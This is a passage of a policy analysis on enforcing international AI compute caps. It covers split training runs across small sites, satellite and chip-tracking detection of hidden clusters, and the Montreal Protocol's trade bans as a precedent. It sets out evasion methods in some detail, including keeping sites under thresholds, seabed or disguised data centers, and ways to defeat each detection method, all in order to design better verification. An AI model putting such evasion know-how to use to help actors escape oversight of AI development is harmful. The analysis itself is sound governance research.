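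At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the Covenant-72B training run, and anyone with suitable chips could join without approval. But a company, Covenant AI, organized the run, a validator program chose whose updates to use, and participants exchanged those updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with Covenant AI, the validator or Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, though some developers were aiming for it.

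The simplest way to cover joint ventures is to require each party to the agreement to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction from knowingly supplying chips, code, data or money to a training run whose total compute exceeds the limit. Lawful partners would then have to ask one another how much compute the whole project uses, and some would rather keep that secret.

### A study of secret training across small sites

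The strictest draft agreement already prohibits split runs, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the draft was written, concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that this ban is difficult to enforce.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded evader could achieve while the authorities are actively looking for it. The evader keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second.

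The run may last 740 days. Rahman derives this from the idea that a very long run is pointless if a later one with better chips, better methods or more money would overtake it:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At today's rates of progress, a training run is worth continuing for about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow annual progress to 6% for hardware and 50% for software, and annual growth in spending to 3%, which would make longer runs worthwhile.

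The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each target. The last column shows how much compute a well-designed single-site run would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-designed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
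| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman concludes that split runs could break every existing or proposed threshold and match current frontier models, but the last column supports a weaker claim. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120 but makes the equivalent run only about three times larger. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so they train a small one for too long. Rahman considers the equivalent-run measure too harsh, since developers often overtrain small models deliberately to make them cheaper to use. Even so, $3.8 billion is a lot to pay for a model that a single site could match with about a fifth of the operations. The simulations also stop well short of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in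 the loosest proposals.

The larger figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more sites. Covenant-72B later did somewhat better than the simulator had predicted. But Rahman assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good text and is willing to risk discovery for two years. To finish in six months, the evader would need roughly four times the chips.

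The draft's threshold covers only processing speed, so a site could stay under it and still have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman proposes also requiring any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register. This would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

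MIRI expects a split training run to be discovered. It wastes compute, so it needs more chips than a centralized run, and the parties to the agreement would locate most existing chips at the start. Buying hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware leaves financial records. Every site needs people to install and repair the hardware, and any of them could report the project for a reward. An inspection of one site might expose the rest. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

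This reasoning is persuasive if a training run needs thousands of sites. MIRI originally spoke of tens of thousands, with technicians visiting each one, but by Rahman's later figures 34 sites are enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP and two are enough for 10^24. Two sites with 16 H100s each would need hardly any staff, and the memory limit would not affect them, because 16 H100s are exactly at the threshold. Only thorough chip tracking would be likely to reveal a project that small.

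Discovery also depends on where the sites are. Rahman rates rewards for informants as highly effective against private evaders but not against states, whose employees are hard for a foreign program to reach. A chip registry that also verified each chip's location would lose less of its effectiveness against states, though Rahman still expects it to be only moderately effective, partly because chips already in use lack the necessary features.

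### Comparing the remedies

Negotiators could lower the limit for a single site, add linked sites together, or count all the compute that goes into a training run.

| Remedy | What it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|
| Lower site limit | Runs spread over still smaller sites | Universities and small companies must register and admit inspectors |
| Adding linked sites | Sites whose connection nobody has noticed | Cloud companies must track links and share customer information |
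| Counting per training run | Runs that the developer hides or understates | Developers must keep records and may have to reveal code and data |

A lower site limit makes evasion more cumbersome. To assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents from unregistered sites, a developer needs at least 10 sites if the limit is 10,000, 100 if it is 1,000, and 6,250 if it is 16. But many ordinary research groups can afford more than 16 H100s, so the strictest limit would cover them too. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a limit below 16 would make tracking harder and more intrusive, and suggests trying a memory limit first. A memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would burden lawful users little, since workstations with four to eight chips and standard eight-chip servers fall well below it.

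Counting linked sites together, as the US rule of November 2026 does, spares small users and puts the burden on cloud companies. It works well within one company, which knows how its own data centers are connected. Kryś and colleagues think a run spread over several companies would be difficult to detect unless the companies share information. With sharing, their customers would lose some confidentiality, and companies that link sites only to balance ordinary traffic would have extra paperwork.

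Governments could instead prevent sites from cooperating. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, so that the group could answer users' questions but not exchange training updates. Lawful developers could not train across groups either. The limit would also have to be very tight, because Covenant-72B's participants trained the model with about 110 megabits per second of upload capacity. Restricting everyone's internet connection would hinder evaders more, but Rahman rejects this as an extreme burden on the public.

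A limit on the total computation used in each training run is the only one of these rules that developers could not, in principle, avoid by splitting the work between sites or countries, because the total would stay the same. It also affects the fewest people. The EU's AI Act already attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a California law does so above 10^26, but neither forbids the training. Checking the total is much more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which data centers log what their chips do and inspectors repeat part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. No such facility exists, and companies would worry about their trade secrets.

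A cap should define the offense per training run, and use site limits and links between sites to decide who has to register and whom to inspect. These rules don't bind sites in countries outside the agreement. If a developer splits a run between a compute haven and a member country, the member can demand records of the whole run from whoever operates the part on its soil. If every site is in the haven, no limit applies, so the developer has no legal reason to split the run. It would do so only because no single location in the haven had enough electricity, or because other governments could find one large site more easily.

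## Finding a large cluster in an uncooperative country

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws as much power as a small city, so it should be much harder to hide than a bank account. This gives enforcers of a compute cap an advantage that tax authorities never had, but only as long as dangerous training needs large sites.

Some compute havens would operate openly and might even advertise for customers. Governments outside the haven have to search for a cluster when the host country denies that it exists, or when a company hides it from its home state.

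### Signs of a large cluster

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of roughly 100 megawatts of it day and night, usually with equipment that stands outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers, three features together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images:

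- cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- a row of backup generators beside the building
- a substation, which connects the site to the power grid

By counting and measuring the fans, analysts can estimate how much power the computing equipment uses:

computing power draw = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. The method goes wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

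Other governments could notice a large data center during construction, before its first big training run, because such sites open in stages over months or years. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs, though they are too coarse to show cooling fans.

The developer also has to buy chips, which leaves sales records, and employ people who might talk. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a training run involves a lot of manual work. Unexpected faults of all kinds stopped Meta's Llama 3 run about once every three hours. A large cluster needs technicians nearby to replug connectors, clean optical fibers and swap failed parts.

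### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Not far below that size, the cooling equipment looks like any other building's.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small (about 2,000 square meters) |
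| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10-megawatt cluster stands out because its building is small but has the cooling plant of a large one.

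There is little direct evidence for the 10-megawatt line. It comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range, and four misses are too few to show that small sites always escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

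Some larger sites may also be hard to recognize. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack of chips uses more power.

Searching a whole country is harder than checking a suspected site. Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi after reading which county they were in, and it often relies on building permits and company announcements. An uncooperative host might publish neither, so searchers would have to scan every plausible building. If a country had 20,000 buildings of the right size, even a program that wrongly flagged only 1% of them would leave analysts with 200 false alarms to rule out.

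### What each method needs from the host

Satellite imagery doesn't require the host's permission, and neither do sales records if the sellers are in countries that have joined the agreement. Most methods that could find smaller sites require some access to the host's territory or companies.

| Method | What it can reveal | Access it needs | How a host or developer can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
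| Satellite images | Construction, cooling, generators, substations | None | Use small sites or disguise the equipment |
| Chip sales and customs records | Buyers and shipments | Help from sellers and their governments | Smuggle or resell the chips |
| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior features in finer detail | The host's airspace | Refuse overflight |
| Electricity records | A heavy load that hardly varies | The host's power companies | Generate power on site |
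| Ground sensors | Vibration and noise from cooling equipment | Ground close to the site | Dampen the vibration |
| Informants | Location, owner and purpose | People willing to talk | Employ few people and watch them closely |
| Inspection | The chips, and possibly their workload | The host's consent | Refuse entry |

A steady 10-megawatt load in electricity records gives investigators a reason to look at a site, but does not identify it as an AI cluster. A data center's load stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. However, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is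 probably too low.

Combining methods helps because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far more power than an ordinary building would. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) likewise suggests using images and public information to choose sites for inspectors to visit. If a country has not agreed to inspections, other governments may suspect that a site holds a large cluster but cannot send inspectors to confirm it.

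### Sites built to stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden cluster of 10,000 running at half its rated speed would take a little over two days to pass 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit on a training run, and more than six years to pass 10^27 FLOP, the loosest.

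The most elaborate hiding place that researchers have studied is the seabed. A Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial data centers under water. Teague and colleagues consider a far larger project with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed steel pods about 35 meters down. They allow 150 to 200 megawatts for it, including networking equipment and newer, denser chips. Seawater would carry the heat away so well that a satellite would probably miss it. Even in a current of only 0.17 meters per second, the warming would be:

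200,000,000 watts ÷ (4,000,000 joules per m³ per °C × 0.17 m/s × 100 m × 10 m) = about 0.3°C

The denominator is the heat that a cubic meter of seawater absorbs per degree, multiplied by the volume flowing past the pods each second. Even where the ocean's surface temperature varies least, it naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water such as a lake, the same kind of site could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to detect.

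Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km of the cluster, and so probably inside the host's territorial waters. They would pick up a hum from the cluster's electrical transformers, but wind farms and ships' generators hum at similar frequencies.

Teague and colleagues still consider the seabed an unlikely choice. Technicians could not reach the chips during a run, so the builder would need a lot of spare equipment. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them are suitable for heavy power cables. Other governments could track those ships during construction.

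A mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be much easier to build and maintain than an underwater site. Equipment could arrive in normal shipments, and nobody would wonder why people came to work there. If a factory had its own gas supply and generators, its power use would not appear in the utility's records, and neighbors would expect it to give off heat. Such a site might be easier to find than an underwater one after it opened, but its construction would attract far less attention.

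### Tracing chips to owners and buildings

Investigators can also start from the chips and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but had located only 15% at particular sites. They call the units chips, but the total matches the 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the figures probably measure compute rather than the number of chips.

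The share at known sites has since risen. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The older figure, 15%, was a share of all compute sold by the end of 2025, about a fifth of which was not yet running. Counting only running compute would raise it to about 19%, so most of the increase must have other causes, such as wider database coverage and the opening of very large sites.

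These percentages understate what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites. In November 2026 its list covered 96 sites, which used up to 15.1 gigawatts for computing in total, an average of 157 megawatts each. Most are in the United States, but the fifth largest by power, at 473 megawatts, is in Malaysia. Large sites are easy to find abroad too, at least where the owner is not hiding them.

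About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million units had no named owner. Chinese customers as a group held 1.12 million of these, leaving 3.36 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates suggests that dozens of smaller cloud companies own much of the remainder, including many that build national AI projects outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that roughly a million units would stay unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

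Smuggling shows that a gap of this size is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Chinese customers had legally bought about 400,000 since 2022. The smuggled chips are enough for 3 to 16 clusters of 100,000, although many buyers probably hold them.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not list their locations, and American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Scher and Thiergart describe a way for each new chip to prove roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server sends a request and gets the chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 km both ways and the chip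 is at most 500 km away by cable. The reply carries a digital signature made with a secret key inside the chip. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

This method needs no inspector in the host country, but it works only for chips that manufacturers have equipped for it. An owner could also disconnect a chip from the internet. The parties would then know that the chip was missing, but not where it had gone.

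### Clusters compared with offshore wealth

A large AI cluster is easier to police than offshore wealth in most respects, but by less than the size of the building suggests.

| | Offshore deposit | Cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Known to the bank and whomever it informs | A building, cooling plant and about 100 megawatts of demand |
| Speed of movement | As fast as a bank transfer | Months or years to build a new site |
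| Possible hosts | Any country with banks and strict secrecy | Countries with spare power and access to chips |
| Foreign suppliers | No physical goods needed | Chips and memory from a handful of companies |

Anyone who can buy satellite images can look for a 100-megawatt data center, whereas tax authorities depended on others to tell them about a Swiss bank account. But the images don't show who controls the site, and a shell company hides the owner of a building as well as it hides the owner of a deposit.

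A developer cannot move a data center's equipment quickly. Cryptocurrency miners took months to move much lighter equipment out of China. A developer that rents computing power can move faster, because it can copy its code and data to a cloud company in another country within hours or days. A haven with idle chips already installed could therefore start running a training project almost as soon as the copying finished.

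Electricity alone does not rule out many countries as hosts for a cluster of this size, since Kazakhstan's Bitcoin miners used enough to run ten of them. Far fewer countries could host a gigawatt site.

A haven cannot make its own chips, which is the most durable advantage for anyone trying to find its clusters. It needs someone to sell or smuggle chips to it, whereas a small country can become a tax haven just by passing a law. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking new chips from the factory remains workable as clusters get smaller, but searching for hidden buildings does not. Smaller clusters make it easier to steal a useful number of chips in transit, but the factories remain few and large.

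### What a satellite image cannot settle

Critics of relying on detection can point out that an image of a data center does not identify its owner, user or workload, and does not stop it from operating. Even in open countries, analysts often cannot tell who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost $9 billion, but it labels the listed user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". Estimates for whole companies are also very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind could have been using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

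The workload is even harder to observe. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the site, and the developer can cut the training network off from the internet. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognize training from measurements such as power use if a state was trying to fool them. They think inspectors might be able to if they could look at the code for a while, but a country outside the agreement would have no duty to show it.

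An implausible explanation for spending on compute can be a clue. Baker and colleagues observe that it would look suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. A more believable cover story, such as running a chatbot for millions of people, would be harder to challenge.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to answer what happens after a site is detected. Finding an undeclared site can lead straight to an inspection if the host country is a party to the agreement, but otherwise the member countries can only ask, threaten or withhold something the host wants.

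Early warning is still useful, although the objection is right about what an image proves. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its peak speed needs about 230 days to pass 10^27 FLOP, and preparing the site usually takes months or longer. Governments that notice the first foundations could therefore have a year or more to put pressure on the host country. If the cap were 10^25 FLOP, the cluster would pass it in just over two days, so governments would have to act before the site opened.

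Acting that early would require the parties to treat every big data center in a non-party as a possible violation, even though nearly all of them serve ordinary customers. A country that wanted to avoid this suspicion could invite inspectors without joining the agreement. If a country refused, the parties would have more reason to suspect it.

### Better algorithms and smaller clusters

Satellites become less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until a cluster one-tenth the size is enough is:

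years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

That is about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, and 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates a rate of about sixfold, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table starts with a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and holds the length of the training run constant.

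| Years from now | Cluster needed at threefold a year | Cluster needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 460 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 77 |

At the slower rate, the cluster takes just over two years to fall below the 10,000 that satellites can reliably find. At the faster rate, it falls below that number early in the second year, and by the fourth year it would fit in one shipping container.

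The real decline may be slower for small clusters. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient but a 10^20 FLOP run only 1.1 times as efficient. If much progress is of this kind, developers with small clusters will benefit less than the table assumes. An agreement that restricted AI research could slow the decline further.

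On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the problem has already begun. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not just from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

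A training run of 10^26 FLOP is small enough that a hidden site might be able to do it. A single 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites can find, could finish the run in about 230 days with its chips at half their rated speed. The resulting model may not be as good as one Anthropic trained with the same compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a developer without its methods would need more compute. The compute figure for a finished model also excludes the experiments that led to it.

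Anthropic once supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10^25 because the higher threshold can miss capable models. The lower threshold works for a law that requires companies to report what they do, but it is much harder to enforce under a cap that depends on finding hidden sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^25 FLOP in about 230 days, and a site of that size looks like a supermarket from above.

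Limits could instead apply to what a model can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies base limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its final stage of training. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms. But someone has to test the model to measure its loss, so this limit would be even harder to check in an uncooperative country than a limit on compute.

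More efficient chips make the search harder too, because satellites detect heat, not computing power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise its computing power per megawatt from about 840 H100-equivalents to about 2,300. At that ratio, a site could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents before its computing equipment drew 10 megawatts.

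Satellite search is therefore most useful for large sites and in the first years of an agreement. The parties would need to start tracking every new chip during those years. If they succeeded, they would have to search only for chips sold before tracking began, and that stock would shrink as old chips failed. If they waited until small clusters were dangerous, they would have to find millions of untracked chips without a reliable way to spot the buildings that held them.

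## The Montreal Protocol's trade ban on non-parties

Governments cannot send inspectors to a forbidden cluster in a country that has not joined the agreement, so they need another form of pressure, such as withholding trade. The best-known treaty that restricts trade with non-parties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Almost every country has joined, and many commentators give much of the credit to the trade ban. But the treaty also paid poorer countries to take part, and cheap substitutes appeared sooner than industry had expected.

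### The fear that production would move

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, drift upward and destroy ozone, and they do the same damage wherever they escape. The original treaty required its parties to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze both for three halons, which are used to fight fires. Later meetings added more chemicals and turned the cuts into complete phase-outs. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

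A CFC maker might have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipped the chemicals, or refrigerators containing them, back to its old customers. Such a shift in production, which economists call leakage, would have given the non-party an industry without protecting the ozone layer.

The treaty reduced the risk by limiting consumption as well as production, using this definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports

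Because imports counted toward consumption, a party could not meet its limit by closing its own plants and importing the same amount. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from their consumption. A party that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party would report consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 70. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

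### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties. The table combines the original text, from the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, with later amendments. The dates are for the main CFCs and halons.

| Paragraph | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parties ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties | January 1, 1990 |
| 2 | Parties ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties | January 1, 1993 |
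| 3 | Parties list products that contain the chemicals and ban imports of them from non-parties | List took effect in May 1992, with bans due within a year |
| 4 | Parties decide whether they can restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decision due by January 1, 1994 |
| 5 | Parties discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals | From 1989 |
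| 6 | Parties give no new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-parties make the chemicals | From 1989 |
| 7 | Paragraphs 5 and 6 do not cover equipment for recycling, destroying or replacing the chemicals | From 1989 |
| 8 | Parties may trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the treaty's limits | No fixed date |
| 9 | A state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical | Added by amendment |

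In the 1987 version, the export ban bound only developing countries. Later amendments extended it to every party.

The product list under paragraph 3 had six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastics and foams). A party could opt out by objecting to the list.

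The rules on technology were weaker than those on the chemicals. A company could still sell a CFC factory to a non-party, although its government had to discourage the sale and could not subsidize or insure it.

Under paragraph 8, a state that stayed outside the protocol could keep trading if it met the limits and submitted data to prove it. A committee of the parties examined such data from non-parties. This exemption made the ban easier to defend as a way of protecting the ozone layer, since a non-party lost trade only if it exceeded the limits or failed to show that it met them.

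Paragraph 9 matters because countries ratify each amendment separately. In 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 one. The import ban has a separate date for each group of chemicals. For HCFCs, a less harmful group that replaced many CFCs, the date in UNEP's current text is January 2004.

### Why the parties gave up on products made with CFCs

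Paragraph 4 could have covered far more trade than the rest of the article. In the late 1980s, manufacturers used CFCs to make a very wide range of goods, from electronics to flash-frozen food, that contained no CFCs when sold.

The treaty's expert panel on technology and economics studied the idea in 1993. According to the OECD, it found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, but only at great expense, and that other products had no traces to detect. A circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent looks the same to a customs officer as one cleaned with water. The panel concluded that the cost of testing far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

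The parties agreed, concluding in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asking the panel to review the question regularly. They met the same difficulty with methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate crops and storage areas. Nobody could reliably tell whether a shipment of grain had been fumigated with it, so the parties restricted trade in cans and cylinders of the chemical but not in the crops. An AI model trained with more compute than a cap allowed would also be this kind of product, because its file does not contain the computing used to train it.

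### How far the ban explains membership

The economist Scott Barrett compares joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A simple version of the reasoning uses three quantities. C is what it would cost a country to give up CFCs, T is what it would lose if the whole world stopped trading the relevant goods with it, and s is the share of that trade that goes to parties. Leaving aside the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, the country should join if:

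s × T > C

With invented figures of $200 million for C and $1 billion for T, the country should join once parties account for more than 20% of its trade, or more than 5% if the treaty also pays $150 million of its costs. Each new member raises s for every country still outside, so payments and trade restrictions reinforce each other.

The threat of a trade ban works only if other countries believe it, and they may doubt it because a country that bans imports usually hurts itself as well as the exporter. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the fear of leakage made the Montreal Protocol's threat credible. If parties had kept trading with non-parties, CFC production would have moved abroad and undone the parties' own cuts, so they had good reason to carry out the ban.

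Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that the trade restrictions never had to be imposed because the threat was enough. But the import ban did take legal effect in 1990, so Barrett probably means that no major trading country stayed outside the protocol long enough to suffer much from the ban.

South Korea, which joined in 1992, provides the strongest evidence that the trade ban worked. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

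Financial aid is a poor explanation for South Korea's decision to join. Early estimates of the country's adjustment costs were much higher than the aid it could expect, and it later agreed not to draw on the treaty's fund. But the OECD points out that South Korea had reasons to join besides the trade ban, including help with new technology and growing public concern about the ozone layer.

Many of the electronics contained no CFCs, so only a ban under paragraph 4 could have kept them out of foreign markets. The parties rejected that ban in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. South Korea therefore seems to have joined partly because of a threat that the parties later found they could not carry out.

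China and India are evidence that the trade ban was not enough by itself. Both had huge home markets and could hope to make their own CFCs, and they said they would join only with adequate financial help. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties met in London in June 1990, although the trade rules had been public since 1987 and the first import ban was already in force. In London the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India. Membership then grew rapidly. By July 2007 rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion.

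The chemical industry's position helped too. DuPont, the main American producer of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if companies had the right incentives. Barrett notes that CFC producers were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they were losing.

Many users of CFCs turned out not to need a similar chemical to replace them. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it expected 49%. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. A country that joined the Protocol in 1992 was giving up much less than it would have expected to in 1987.

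China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while exports by Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology rose. The treaty's ban on refrigerators from non-parties was not yet in force, so either buyers were already avoiding CFCs or importers were preparing for the ban, and the export figures don't show which.

In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), a book-length study of these rules, Brack concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the different incentives, but suggests a plausible sequence in which the fund brought in China and India, and the trade ban then made it costly for almost everyone else to stay out. This sequence fits the cases better than the fund or the ban alone. The ban put strong pressure on countries that depended on exports to the parties,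 but much less on countries that could supply themselves.

The OECD also found very few documented cases of CFC makers moving to non-parties. This is weak evidence of the ban's separate effect, since there were soon hardly any non-parties to move to. Production grew in developing countries that had joined and were still in their grace period. China's CFC output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that has investigated the trade undercover since the 1990s.

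### Smuggling between members

Rich countries stopped making CFCs for most purposes in the mid-1990s, but millions of their refrigerators and air conditioners still needed refills. Factories in China could legally keep making CFCs, and Russia made them in breach of its limits. Both countries were parties, so the ban on trade with non-parties did not cover trade with them.

The illegal trade was large, though estimates vary widely:

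| Market | Estimated illegal trade | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994–95 | US authorities |
| European Union | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year | Industry analysts |
| World | 20,000 tonnes a year | OECD |
| World | Up to 38,000 tons in the mid-1990s | Industry history |

The first two estimates appear in the Environmental Investigation Agency's report, and the last in *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*.

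Smugglers disguised their shipments as legal trade. The treaty did not limit trade in recycled CFCs, so some smugglers labeled new CFCs as recycled. Others declared that a cargo was passing through the United States on its way to Latin America and then sold it in Florida.

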